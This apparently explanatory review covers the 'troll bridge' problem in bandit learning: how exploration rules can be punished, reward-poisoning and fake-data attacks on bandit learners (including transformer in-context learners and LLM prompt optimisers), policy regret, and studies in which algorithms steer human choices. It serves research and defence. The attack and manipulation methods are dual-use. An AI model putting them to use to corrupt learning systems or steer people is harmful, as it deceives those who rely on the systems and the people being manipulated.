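The agent gives up after a single failure because it is impatient. At this discount rate, all future rounds together count for only three times as much as the present one. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) proves that for sufficiently patient agents the Gittins index equals a kind of upper confidence bound. A patient agent would therefore accept many more failures before giving up, much as UCB1 does.

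This troll has a harder job than the one that watches a coin, because a Gittins agent has no separate exploration step. The agent computes a single number for each action, called its index. To work out the value the agent places on information, the troll must know the agent's beliefs and discount rate, then subtract the action's expected payoff from its index.

### The dispute over Thompson sampling

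In Thompson sampling, the agent randomly draws one possible payoff for each action from its beliefs about that action, then takes the action with the highest draw. An action the agent is unsure about will sometimes get the highest draw, so the agent will try it. Cowan and colleagues ran a version of this method 100 times on a problem with three states, for 10,000 rounds each time, and it lost less than either the optimistic method or the quota method.

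*Musings on Exploration* at first described Thompson sampling as the only method its author knew of that had no exploration for a troll to target. A commenter objected that the method still randomises over what the agent believes about the world, so it is vulnerable. The author replied that Thompson sampling makes every decision by one rule, so a crossing does not have the two separate causes that the troll relies on, but conceded that a troll could strike whenever crossing was not the agent's highest-ranked action.

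That concession seems right, though it changes what the troll is looking for. A Thompson agent never overrides its own judgement, because it always takes the action that is best according to the beliefs it has drawn. It need not rank the actions by their average payoff, so the troll has to compute that ranking itself by averaging over the agent's beliefs. The agent must hold those beliefs to draw from them, so a troll that can read them can easily compute the ranking.

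To see how the agent fares, let it know that staying pays 0.5 and describe its belief about how often crossing succeeds by a Beta(1,3) distribution. This has a mean of 0.25, and the probability that a draw exceeds 0.5 is (½)³, or 1/8. The agent therefore crosses with probability 1/8 in the first round. Each failure raises the second parameter by one, which halves the probability of another crossing. The agent waits 8 rounds on average for its first crossing, another 16 for its second, 32 for its third, and so on. The first 17 waits add up to

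8 · (2¹⁷ − 1) = 1,048,568 rounds,

so in a million rounds the agent crosses about 17 times. All 17 crossings fail. After s failures its average estimate is 1/(s + 4), so crossing never comes close to being its top-ranked action. An agent that starts with Beta(3,1), which has a mean of 0.75, crosses with probability 7/8 in the first round, receives 1 whenever it crosses, and soon crosses almost every time.

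Misleading early evidence alone would not cause this. Cowan and colleagues also tried their three methods with the first 60 actions and outcomes rigged so that the worse action looked better in every state. The outcomes were genuine from the 61st step, so exploration could correct the false impression. At the bridge, exploration itself produces the false impression and keeps producing it for as long as the agent explores.

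### One troll for all the methods

Each troll so far has needed its own test: a coin, a bonus, a price or a ranking. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) describes a formal setting in which a single test can replace them all. An ordinary environment is a function that takes the history of the agent's actions, observations and rewards and returns the next observation and reward. An extended environment also takes the agent itself as an input, so it can simulate the agent and react to what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

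The simulation can even be of an altered agent. In one of Alexander and colleagues' examples, the environment runs a copy of the agent that learns at half the speed, and rewards the agent for doing what the copy would have done. A troll can use the same device. It runs a copy of the agent with exploration switched off, shows the copy the same history, and pays as follows:

- 0.5 if the agent stays;
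- 1 if the agent crosses and the copy would have crossed too;
- 0 if the agent crosses and the copy would have stayed.

Switching exploration off means setting ε, the uncertainty bonus or the value placed on information to zero. For Thompson sampling, it means replacing the random draw with the average of the agent's beliefs. The troll then no longer needs to see any random draws, so keeping them secret does not protect the agent.

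This troll is also milder than the original. If a coin toss makes an agent cross when it would have crossed anyway, the copy crosses too and the agent gets 1. An epsilon-exploring agent that starts with a high estimate now earns 0.975 a round instead of 0.925, and exploratory crossings can no longer lead it to stop crossing. An agent that starts with a low estimate gains nothing from the change.

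| Method | Failed crossings, low start | Total payoff, low start | Total payoff, high start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-exploration (10% of rounds) | 50,000 | 475,000 | 975,000 |
| UCB1 | 110 | 499,945 | 999,945 |
| Thompson sampling | 17 | 499,991 | almost 1,000,000 |
| Gittins index (discount 0.75) | 1 | 499,999.5 | 1,000,000 |

The figures are approximate averages for a million rounds, with the starting beliefs from the examples. The Gittins agent with the low start is indifferent between its two actions if it ignores information, and the table assumes that its copy then stays. More efficient methods waste far fewer rounds on failed crossings, but the last two columns differ by about 500,000 in every row. Nearly all of the loss comes from deliberate crossings that the agent never makes, and more efficient exploration does not recover it.

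Alexander and colleagues provide some experimental evidence that standard learners do badly when rewards depend on what they would have done. In one of their environments, a quarter of the rooms contain a button, and the agent gains 1 for pushing it and loses 1 for leaving it alone. In a room without a button, the environment simulates the agent to see whether it would have pushed one. The agent loses 1 if it would have and gains 1 if not. Pushing every button yields −0.5 a round on average, and never pushing yields +0.5. Four standard learning algorithms, each run for 100,000 steps with five random seeds, averaged between −0.24 and −0.50. In a room with a button, pushing always looks better, and nothing in the agent's history connects pushing with the losses in rooms without one. The environment does not specifically target exploration, so these results support the analysis of the bridge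 only indirectly.

The same paper proposes a modification that helps in some of these environments. The agent checks whether it would have taken every action in the history it has been shown. If not, it concludes that the situation is unreal and keeps repeating one fixed action. This never changes its behaviour in reality, but it makes its simulated behaviour in impossible situations much easier to predict. The modification improved the results of two standard algorithms in environments that rewarded them for acting as if they had received no rewards or had learned at half the speed. It would not help a low-starting agent at the bridge, because the exploration-free copy would see a history with crossings it would never have made and would keep repeating its own first choice, which was to stay.

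### From cases to a general proof

The post generalises from a list of algorithms and presents its claim only as plausible. Part of a general argument is that an agent that starts with a low estimate of the value of crossing sees only failures, so its record is identical to the one it would have at a broken bridge that always pays 0. It must therefore behave the same way at both bridges, so any method that learns to avoid a broken bridge will also avoid the troll's.

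A good learner also cannot avoid giving the troll something to punish. Auer and colleagues cite a 1985 theorem by Lai and Robbins on how often an agent must try an inferior action to do well in every ordinary bandit problem. Under mild assumptions, the number of trials must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. For a bridge that always fails, compared with a sure 0.5, the theorem's formula again gives about log₂ n trials in n rounds. An agent that crossed much less often would sometimes miss a bridge that was worth crossing. The Gittins agent escapes this requirement because it discounts the future and will give up early, but the troll can still punish it.

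We lack a definition of exploration that applies to every agent. The troll needs a copy of the agent that doesn't explore, but a program may have no separate exploration part to switch off. For example, a programmer could write UCB1 so that the sum of the average and the bonus is labelled the agent's estimate. The agent would then appear to take its top-rated action in every round. It would behave identically to standard UCB1, but a troll that relied on the program's own estimates would blow up the bridge under one and not the other. Alexander and colleagues similarly prove that two agents can act identically in every situation they could reach and still earn different amounts in the same extended environment, because the environment also simulates them in situations they could not reach.

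A proof would also have to account for the agent's initial estimates. An agent that starts with high estimates for every action will cross this bridge, unless the troll counts initial optimism as exploration. The proof would also have to show that crossing was a good action for the agent to take deliberately. Without that condition the claim is trivial, because for any agent whose next action is predictable, one can describe an environment that gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for the alternative. Such an environment works equally well against agents that never explore, so it isn't evidence of a weakness in exploration rules.

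### Is it unfair to punish exploration?

*Musings on Exploration* does not treat the vulnerability of so many methods as a reason to give up exploring. Its case for calling the bridge unfair, which is that the troll disables randomised trials, rests on a general principle: if good performance in some environment depends on an assumption, one should not demand good performance where the assumption is false. (The post has other objections to exploration steps.)

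As stated, this argument covers only some of the post's own cases. A randomised trial is informative because the coin toss affects the result only through the action it selects. The original troll breaks that condition by reacting to the toss. But the troll also defeats UCB1, the quota method and the Gittins index, which don't run randomised trials. The argument needs the broader premise that an action gives the same reward whether the agent takes it to learn or because it rates that action best. Anyone who learns by trying things relies on this premise, whether or not they randomise.

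The argument is quite strong in this broader form. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.3 to a bridge that always holds and 0.7 to one that is always broken, so it expects 0.3 from crossing and 0.5 from staying. With a million rounds ahead, it should still cross once, because the trial loses 0.2 on average but brings an expected gain of about 150,000. Now suppose the troll's bridge replaces the sound one. The copy that ignores the value of information compares 0.3 with 0.5 and stays, so the trial crossing yields 0 at either bridge and the agent can't tell which one it has found. An agent that gave the troll's bridge a probability above 0.5 would cross deliberately and find out at once whether it was right, but an agent with a lower probability can't learn the truth by trying. Since refusing to cross is the correct response to a broken bridge, it is hard to say what the agent has done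 wrong.

The post is less convincing when it suggests that the bridge is merely contrived to defeat algorithms with explicit exploration steps. Alexander and colleagues face a similar question because they want to measure an agent by its average performance over all suitable extended environments. They give simpler environments more weight and hope that this favours natural ones. They call environments built specifically to punish their own modification contrived, but they admit that simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it and that nobody knows which language is the natural choice. By that standard, the bridge can be given a low weight, but there is no clear ground for excluding it.

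Payoffs like the troll's can also arise even when nobody wants to punish exploration. When an agent ranks actions by their past results, the troll's rule in effect rewards crossings that follow a good record and penalises those that follow a bad one. Lenders do something similar. A firm whose first ventures failed pays more for its next loan, which makes the next venture more likely to fail, though it might have succeeded on the terms offered to a firm with a better record.

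The argument from unfairness also assumes that the agent meets the bridge by bad luck. If someone who knows how the agent explores can choose or change the agent's payoffs, the designer has to expect the environments that the argument excludes.

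## Reward attacks on learning algorithms and the limits of regret guarantees

Machine-learning researchers have studied reward attacks on bandit learners since 2018. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) describe an attacker who sees each action the learner takes and the resulting reward, and who can change the reward before the learner records it. The attacker tries to make the learner take one particular inferior action, the target, in nearly every round while keeping the total size of the changes small. The attacker knows how the learner chooses actions and how noisy the rewards are, but not any action's average reward.

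### The first attacks

The attack on epsilon-exploration does not change the target's payoffs. Whenever the learner takes another action, the attacker subtracts just enough from the payoff to keep the learner's average for that action a safety margin below its average for the target. The margin is needed because the target's average may later fall by chance. Suppose the target averages 0.5, the margin is 0.1, and the learner has tried another action four times, with a recorded average of 0.4. The fifth trial pays 1, which would raise the recorded total from 1.6 to 2.6. To keep the average at 0.4, the total must be 2.0, so the attacker subtracts 0.6.

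The target now always has the highest average, so the learner takes it whenever it is not exploring. The learner tries other actions only when it explores, and the attacker has to alter the reward each time. Jun and colleagues assume, as is usual in this literature, that the learner explores with a probability proportional to 1/t in round t. The number of exploration rounds then grows logarithmically with the total number of rounds T, and so does the total amount by which the attacker must change the rewards.

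At the bridge, where the reward is 0.5 for staying and 1 for crossing, an agent that explores with probability 1/t crosses about seven times in a million rounds under this attack, counting its first trial. The attacker needs to subtract slightly over 0.5 each time, less than 4 in total, and the agent loses nearly 500,000 in reward. If the agent kept exploring on 10% of rounds, it would cross 50,000 times and the attacker would have to subtract about 25,000. Only exploration, therefore, forces the attacker to subtract a large total. In a simulation with two actions, the attacked learner took the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack.

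UCB1 and its relatives have no separate exploration rounds, so the attacker has to outweigh the uncertainty bonus. In the version that Jun and colleagues attack, the bonus after s trials is 3σ√(ln t / s), where σ measures the noise. The attacker pushes the average of every other action below the target's by the usual margin plus an extra amount Δ. The learner returns to such an action only while its bonus exceeds Δ, and the paper proves that it does so at most

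2 + 9σ² ln T / Δ²

times. An attacker who knows T in advance can set Δ to 3σ√(ln T), which limits the learner to three trials of each other action. In simulations of ten million rounds, the learner took the target in all but two. Without the attack it took the target 156 times. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, achieved a cost that grows only with √(log T) without fixing T in advance, and proved the first lower bound on what an attack must cost.

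These attackers had to know the learner's algorithm, but the attacker in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) does not. It records the true payoffs, uses them to estimate how much better each other action could be than the target, and subtracts that amount from the payoff whenever the learner takes that action. The learner then faces what looks like an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best action. Any learner that does well on ordinary bandit problems will therefore learn to choose the target, and the better the learner is, the fewer payoffs the attacker has to change.

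In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) state a general rule, adapted from earlier work, about regret, the shortfall from what the best single action would have earned. If a learner's regret without an attack is R, an attacker who changes the rewards by a total amount proportional to R can make it lose a fixed share of its payoff in every round.

### An attacker who sees the action but not the reason

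Unlike the troll, which responds to why the agent crossed, the attacker responds only to the action itself, so it spoils deliberate crossings too. A high initial estimate protects an agent from the troll but not from the attacker, because the agent crosses deliberately and keeps recording payoffs below 0.5 until its estimate is too low for it to choose crossing. Keeping separate records for deliberate and exploratory crossings would not help either, because the attacker falsifies both.

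A reward attack also differs from the troll's threat because the attacker changes only the payoff that the agent records. An agent that ignored the false record and kept crossing would still earn 1 a round. Researchers therefore measure regret on the true payoffs, and a defence succeeds if it keeps the false ones from misleading the agent. The troll, by contrast, really does blow up the bridge, so the zero in the agent's record is correct.

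However, once an attack on an epsilon-exploring agent has succeeded, the agent observes the same thing in both cases. It crosses only when exploring, and every crossing appears to fail, although the attacker never needs to know which rounds are exploratory.

### Attacks under tighter limits

Early attackers could alter every payoff by any amount, but according to *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), a simple check of the payoffs easily detects their attacks on UCB1 and epsilon-exploration.

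Someone who wants to promote a restaurant in a recommendation app cannot rewrite real customers' ratings, but can open fake accounts. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only add false records, each within the normal range of ratings. The attacker waits until the learner has tried a competing action a certain number of times, then adds enough minimum ratings to pull its average below that of the action being promoted. The learner's exploration rule then keeps it away from the competing action. For UCB, the time until the learner tries that action again grows exponentially with the number of false records.

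They tested this on ratings of ten films, with the least popular one as the target. In a million rounds, the learner chose the target 99.68% of the time. It chose each of the other nine about 346 times before the attacker added false records, and never afterwards. When the attacker added the same records at random times, the learner chose the target only 0.02% of the time. A few hundred false low ratings can greatly lower the average of an action that has a few hundred real ones, but they barely change the average of one that already has hundreds of thousands.

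Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, study a more restricted attacker, who must plant all the false records before the learner starts work, as when a company gives a new system its old customer data. If the target's average rating is clearly above the minimum, the number of false records needed to attack UCB still grows only with log T. If the average is close to the minimum, the attacker must also promote the target with false top ratings, and the number of false records rises to the order of T^(2/3) · (K log T)^(1/3) for K actions. With two actions, ratings from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.5, their formula gives about 59,000 false records for a million rounds, two thirds of which are top ratings for the target.

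Inflating the target action's rewards requires a lot of tampering because the effect fades. The learner keeps taking the target, and the real low payoffs gradually outweigh the false high ones. False low rewards for the other actions keep their effect because the learner has stopped taking those actions and collects no data that would contradict them. The 5-and-10 agent's error persisted for the same reason, and here an attacker can choose which errors to plant.

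### Defences that assume a budget

Older defences relied on choosing actions at random. If the attacker has to decide on its changes before the learner draws an action, it cannot know which reward is worth altering, so it must alter rewards in every round. An attacker who sees the action first can wait until the learner picks one whose reward is worth altering, so Wang and colleagues avoid random choice. Their simplest learner knows the attacker's budget C, the most by which the attacker can change rewards in total. It takes all the remaining actions in turn and discards one only when its average reward is too low for chance and an attack of size C to explain. Since such an attack can shift an average of N rewards by at most C/N, the learner widens its usual margin of error by that amount. This adds regret proportional to K · C, where K is the number of actions, and Wang and colleagues prove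 that some attack forces at least that much on any learner.

If the learner does not know the budget C, the extra regret of their best-known variant grows with C². A budget of the order of √T, or 1,000 in a million rounds, is then enough to make the extra regret grow linearly with the number of rounds T.

None of this applies to the bridge. Suppose the learner allows for an attacker that can change payoffs by up to C in total, and the troll treats the learner's trials as exploration. Every crossing then fails, so crossing averages 0, compared with 0.5 for staying. Ignoring chance, the learner discards crossing when 0.5 exceeds 2C/N, where N is the number of failed crossings. This happens after 4C failures, when the troll has destroyed four times as much payoff as the learner allowed for. Raising C only increases the number of failed crossings, because the troll has no limit on how much payoff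 it can destroy.

The attacker in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) is the most like the troll. Many learners that choose at random divide each payoff by the probability of the action they took, so that rarely taken actions count fully in their estimates. The attacker does nothing in most rounds and changes the payoff when the learner happens to draw an unlikely action. If that action had a probability of 1%, changing its payoff by one unit shifts the estimate by 100 units. When an agent favours staying, its unlikely draws are its exploratory crossings, so this attacker picks exactly the rounds that the troll would. When an agent favours crossing, the attacker can no longer tell from the action's probability whether the agent is exploring.

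Di and Gu's remedy limits how strongly any one payoff can move an estimate, using a measure for each action in place of its probability. Provided the budget is known, which is again essential, the learner's regret matches the best known rate without an attack, plus an unavoidable term proportional to C (both up to logarithmic factors).

An older result suggests that an agent can sometimes do without an exploration rule. In *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020) consider learners that receive some information about their situation before each choice. If the situations vary enough, a learner that always takes the action it rates best is provably robust, even without knowing C, because the variety provides the evidence it would otherwise need to get by exploring. An agent that meets the same bridge every day lacks this variety.

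### Learners that choose by trial inside a prompt

A trained neural network can also learn from payoffs without changing its weights, by reading a record of its past actions and their results. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to choose actions this way and then attacked it. Each problem had five actions and lasted 500 rounds, and the attacker could alter the payoff in 40% of rounds. The table gives the average total regret. Each attack was trained against the learner in its row, except in the last row, where it was trained against another copy of that learner from a separate training run.

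| Learner | Regret without attack | Regret under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 |
| UCB variant designed to resist false payoffs | 15.8 | 82.5 |
| Transformer, ordinary training | 11.5 | 59.4 |
| Transformer, trained against attackers | 13.0 | 24.2 |

Training against attackers helped far more than the standard robust method, but the protection depended on the kind of attacker. When the attacker could adapt to the learner's past behaviour, the regret of a transformer trained only against fixed attacks rose to 88.1. A transformer trained against adaptive attackers limited its regret to 37.1, but still had a regret of 21.3 when nobody attacked.

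*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) shows that systems that use a language model to improve prompts from scored trials can end up with harmful prompts if someone tampers with the scores. An attacker may also be able to mislead a language model without changing the payoffs. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave language models three actions with fixed payoffs and no noise, a problem that a standard bandit algorithm solves within a few turns. Changing only the names of the actions moved the models from nearly the best possible results to nearly the worst. The models relied on what the names led them to expect over the payoffs they had seen, and prompts that encouraged exploration reduced the problem.

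### What ordinary regret compares

Another branch of bandit theory assumes that an adversary sets the payoffs, so it might seem suited to dealing with the troll. Its best-known algorithm, Exp3, chooses actions at random, favoring those with higher estimated past payoffs. For k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected regret over T rounds is at most √(7Tk ln k), even if the adversary reacts to what the learner does. With two actions and a million rounds, this bound is about 3,100, or 0.3% of the largest possible total payoff.

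The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that when the adversary reacts, this kind of regret compares the learner with something that could not have happened. Let rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the payoff in round t after the actions a₁ to aₜ. Rewritten for payoffs instead of losses, the expected ordinary regret relative to a fixed action y is

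the sum over t of rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, y) − rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

The adversary reacts to the learner's actual past, but the comparison collects the payoff for y. Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead, in which the adversary also reacts to y:

the sum over t of rₜ(y, …, y) − rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

In both cases, one takes the y that makes the figure largest. If the adversary ignores the learner's past actions, the two are equal.

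In the troll bridge problem, the best fixed action on the payoffs as they occurred can differ from the policy that would earn the most. Suppose the troll judges each crossing by a copy of the agent with exploration switched off. An agent that rates staying higher would have received 0 for crossing in any round, so staying is the best fixed action on those payoffs. But an agent that always crosses deliberately earns 1 in every round. The approximate figures over a million rounds are as follows.

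| Agent | Total payoff | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never crosses | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 |
| UCB1, low initial estimate | 499,945 | 55 | 500,055 |
| Epsilon-exploration (10%), low initial estimate | 475,000 | 25,000 | 525,000 |
| Epsilon-exploration (10%), high initial estimate | 975,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |

The agent that never crosses has a perfect score on ordinary regret. The last two agents have the same ordinary regret, but one earns more than twice as much as the other. Arora and colleagues warn that a learner can keep its regret low by making the alternatives look bad, and the agents that stay on the near side do this unintentionally. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts.

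The last column goes slightly beyond the 2012 definition, which compares sequences of actions. The troll responds to the agent's reasons, so actions alone do not determine the reward. If the troll kept judging each crossing by what the original pessimistic agent would have done, even an unbroken series of crossings would earn nothing. The comparison therefore has to be with an agent that has a different policy. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines policy regret in this way. Its adversary responds to the learner's recent policies, and its benchmark is the best fixed policy together with the responses that policy would have produced.

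Exp3 can satisfy its regret guarantee and still do badly. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that repeats Exp3's calculations and makes each action's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 will take it. Exp3's probabilities then settle at equal values. With two actions, it loses about half a unit per round, while an agent that always took the same action would lose almost nothing per round in the long run. Like the troll, this adversary computes what the learner is inclined to do, but it favours unlikely actions instead of punishing them.

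### Adversaries with short and long memories

An agent can keep its policy regret low if the adversary responds only to recent actions. For example, a troll that cannot see the agent's reasons might judge it by its past actions, so that the bridge holds only if the agent also crossed in each of the previous ten rounds. Occasional exploratory crossings would all fail. An agent that always stays has no ordinary regret, but over a million rounds it earns 499,990 less than one that always crosses.

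Arora and colleagues' solution is to try each action for longer. The learner divides the rounds into batches, repeats one action throughout each batch, and treats the average payoff as a single observation. For Exp3 with two actions and a million rounds, their formula gives batches of about 47 rounds. If the learner spends a batch crossing after a batch of staying, the first ten crossings fail and the other 37 succeed, for an average of 0.79, so the learner can discover that crossing is better than staying. Their theorem limits its policy regret to about 234,000, which rules out staying on the near side throughout. The policy regret of this version of Exp3 grows with T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds, so the regret per round shrinks to zero.

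Crossing in batches does not stop a troll that acts on the agent's reason for starting. If the agent started the batch in order to learn, the troll can destroy all 47 crossings.

Arora and colleagues prove that for every learner, some adversary with unlimited memory causes policy regret proportional to T. The adversary works out which action the learner is most likely to take first. If the learner takes it, the payoff in every later round is 0 whatever the learner does; otherwise it is 1. With two actions, the likelier one has a probability of at least a half, so the learner's expected policy regret is at least about half a million over a million rounds. Its ordinary regret is zero, because both actions have the same payoff within each round. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends the construction to games in which the situation changes from round to round, where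 the learner's first choice of policy can force low payoffs in every later episode.

The theorem rules out a learning algorithm with low policy regret in every environment with memory, so any guarantee that covers the bridge has to assume something about how the troll responds. The theorem is not evidence against exploration rules in particular, because the adversary relies on an action whose bad consequences can never be undone, which harms learners that never explore as easily as those that do. It also does not prove that no agent can learn to cross the bridge, since the troll gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent crosses deliberately, however many earlier crossings failed.

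## Whether people can be manipulated in the same way

*Musings on Exploration* suggests that a person might do no better at the bridge than a program. The post imagines a traveller who does not know how the bridge works, and a troll that blows it up whenever the traveller thinks "I feel like doing something unusual and seeing what happens". It suggests that this traveller might also end up staying on the near side for good.

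People may be open to the same manipulation, but this is a guess. It would work only if people gave up on a good option after some bad results and something in their surroundings could detect when they were exploring. Psychologists have good evidence that people give up too early, and they have shown that a program can steer people's choices by deciding when to reward them. But no published experiment seems to have tested what happens when an option fails only if people choose it in order to explore.

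### Giving up on a good option too early

People and organisations often avoid risk and resist change. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, argue that learning from experience can produce this behaviour, which is usually attributed to character. People repeat what has worked and drop what has not, so they rarely retry an option that starts badly. Denrell and March call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one.

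Suppose an unfamiliar option pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, while a familiar one always pays 0.4. People try the unfamiliar option and stay with it until its average payoff drops below 0.4. Half get 0 on the first try and give up. Others start well but have a bad run later, and about three quarters eventually abandon the better option. Overrating the option does not last, because someone who gets 1 on the first try keeps choosing it and learns that it pays 0.5 on average. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to people who never drop an option completely but choose it less often when they think it is worse.

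These results are theoretical. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, tested for the effect in experiments and found what they call a learning trap, a false belief that persists even after extensive experience. Their participants saw a series of cartoon creatures, such as bees, and decided whether to approach each one. They earned points for approaching a harmless bee and lost points for approaching a dangerous one. If they avoided a bee, they lost no points but learned nothing about it.

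A bee was dangerous only if it had two features together, such as spots and antennae. Someone stung by such a bee might decide to avoid all spotted bees. That rule prevents every sting, so it seems to work perfectly, but it also gives up the points from harmless spotted bees. *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) reports that about 45% of Rich and Gureckis's participants settled on a one-feature rule, and only about 20% found the correct rule. FORRT's *The limits of learning*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two successful replications. In one, the effect was 0.46 standard deviations, somewhat smaller than the original 0.60.

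The order of early experiences can make people more likely to get stuck with a wrong rule. Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, had 456 people play a version of the bee game in which a harmless bee earned them 1 point and a dangerous one lost them 3. Some participants met the bees in random order. Others first met harmless bees that all lacked one of the two dangerous features, then the dangerous bees, and only later the harmless bees that had that feature. This order made it look as if that feature alone made a bee dangerous. After 96 rounds of learning, 21% of people who saw the random order used a one-feature rule, compared with 43% of those who saw the misleading one. Over 16 rounds, the correct rule earns 12 points and a one-feature rule earns 8.

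When Liu and colleagues showed participants what every bee would have done, including the bees they avoided, only 8% of those given the misleading order ended up with a one-feature rule. The early losses did lasting damage only when people could not see what the avoided bees would have done.

The 5-and-10 agent fails in the same way, but the bridge is different because the result of crossing depends on the agent's reason for crossing. A harmless spotted bee gives 1 point to anyone who approaches it, whatever their reason, so a few more tries would correct the mistake of avoiding it. Even so, the experiments suggest that a troll could manipulate people with little effort. An agent with a fixed exploration rate keeps testing the bridge forever, while many people might stop after a few failures.

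There is less evidence that early misfortune makes people explore less in general. A 2022 study reported that adults with adverse childhoods explored less in a simulated apple-picking task. Transparent Replications repeated the experiment in *Report #13* and did not confirm the main finding, although the result was in the same direction.

### Steering choices by timing rewards

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to find out how well a designer can bias people's choices. A participant chooses between two options 100 times and sees only whether the chosen option paid a reward. The designer decides which rounds carry rewards but must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option, so neither is better overall. The designer tries to get participants to choose one option, the target, as often as possible.

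An obvious schedule gives the target its rewards at the start and the other option its rewards at the end. Dan and Loewenstein tried this on a simulated value-based learner, which chose the target 55% of the time. A schedule optimised for this learner raised the figure to 64%, and one that also adapted to each choice raised it to 70%. But when they optimised the adaptive schedule for a different model of how people choose, the figure was only 52%. A designer who calculates a schedule therefore needs a good model of how the person chooses.

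Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, obtained such a model by training a neural network to predict the choices of 484 people who had played the game with no adversary adapting to them. They froze this network and used it as a stand-in for a person while they trained a second network, the adversary. In each round, the adversary decided which options would carry a reward, and scored a point whenever the simulated person chose the target. This training took hundreds of thousands of steps, so using real people would have been far too slow.

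Finally, they ran the adversary against 157 new participants online. The first network took in each person's choices and rewards, and the adversary used that network's internal state to plan the next round. Participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from people with no preference. There was no separate control group. The adversary did better against its training partner, at 76%, perhaps because the new participants came from a different population.

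The competition produced almost the same figure by simpler means. Its organisers recruited 3,521 people and assigned each to one algorithm. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) designed the winner without a mathematical model of choice, as they describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They assumed that people enjoy finding a pattern and dislike losing it. Their algorithm therefore rewarded every second choice of the target, later every third, and so on up to every fifth, before shortening the intervals again. The pattern stopped if a participant chose the other option and resumed only when they returned to the target.

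| How the rewards were scheduled | Who chose | Share choosing the target |
|---|---|---|
| Target's rewards first, other option's last | Simulated learner | 55% |
| Fixed schedule, right model of the learner | Simulated learner | 64% |
| Adaptive schedule, right model | Simulated learner | 70% |
| Adaptive schedule, wrong model | Simulated learner | 52% |
| Trained adversary (Dezfouli and colleagues) | 157 people | 70% |
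| Pattern-based algorithm (Shani-Narkiss and colleagues) | 262 people | 69.8% |

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues entered two nearly identical versions in the contest, which scored 70.4% and 69.2% with different participants. The similar scores make it less likely that the winning result was due mainly to luck, which often helps contest winners.

Both experiments show that people can develop a clear preference between options that offer the same number of rewards, but not that people would make large sacrifices. Each reward was worth one cent, and participants facing the pattern-based algorithm earned about as much as they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest, so favoring one side cost about three cents. People might examine both options more carefully if more money were at stake.

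Dezfouli and colleagues also used their method in a trust game. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units and could pass some to a partner. The experimenter tripled the amount passed, and the partner decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings played the partner in games with 209 people. It first returned generous amounts to gain their trust, then sharply reduced its repayments. A second adversary, trained to equalise earnings, reduced the gap between the players in games with 155 other people.

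In a third task, participants had to press a key for a common shape and not press it for a rare one. The adversary chose when the rare shape appeared, without seeing anyone's responses, and this raised the average number of errors over 350 rounds from 9.5 to 11.7.

### Punishing people only when they explore

Steering people with rewards does not require knowing why they choose as they do. To test the conjecture about the bridge, an experimenter could give half the participants a good first impression of an option and half a bad one, then make the option fail only when someone chose it out of curiosity. If the conjecture is right, the two groups should remain different even if everyone keeps trying the option occasionally. With an ordinary good option, those tries should make the groups converge. The experimenter would need to make sure that people kept trying the option, because otherwise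 a learning trap could produce the same result.

The pattern-based algorithm comes closest to such a test. When people chose the other option, it classed the choice as exploration and broke the pattern, a penalty its designers intended as a deterrent. It did this whatever the reason for the choice, so it also penalised people who had come to believe that the other option was better. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues did not test a version without the penalty, and people may have avoided the other option simply because the algorithm hid its rewards and they rarely found any.

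Hiding rewards can have much the same effect as the troll. Dezfouli and colleagues found in simulations that their adversary tended to reward the non-target option in rounds when the person was unlikely to choose it. Some simulated people habitually tried that option once and then went back to the target. The adversary gave no reward for that one try, then put a reward on the non-target option in the next round, when they had gone back to the target.

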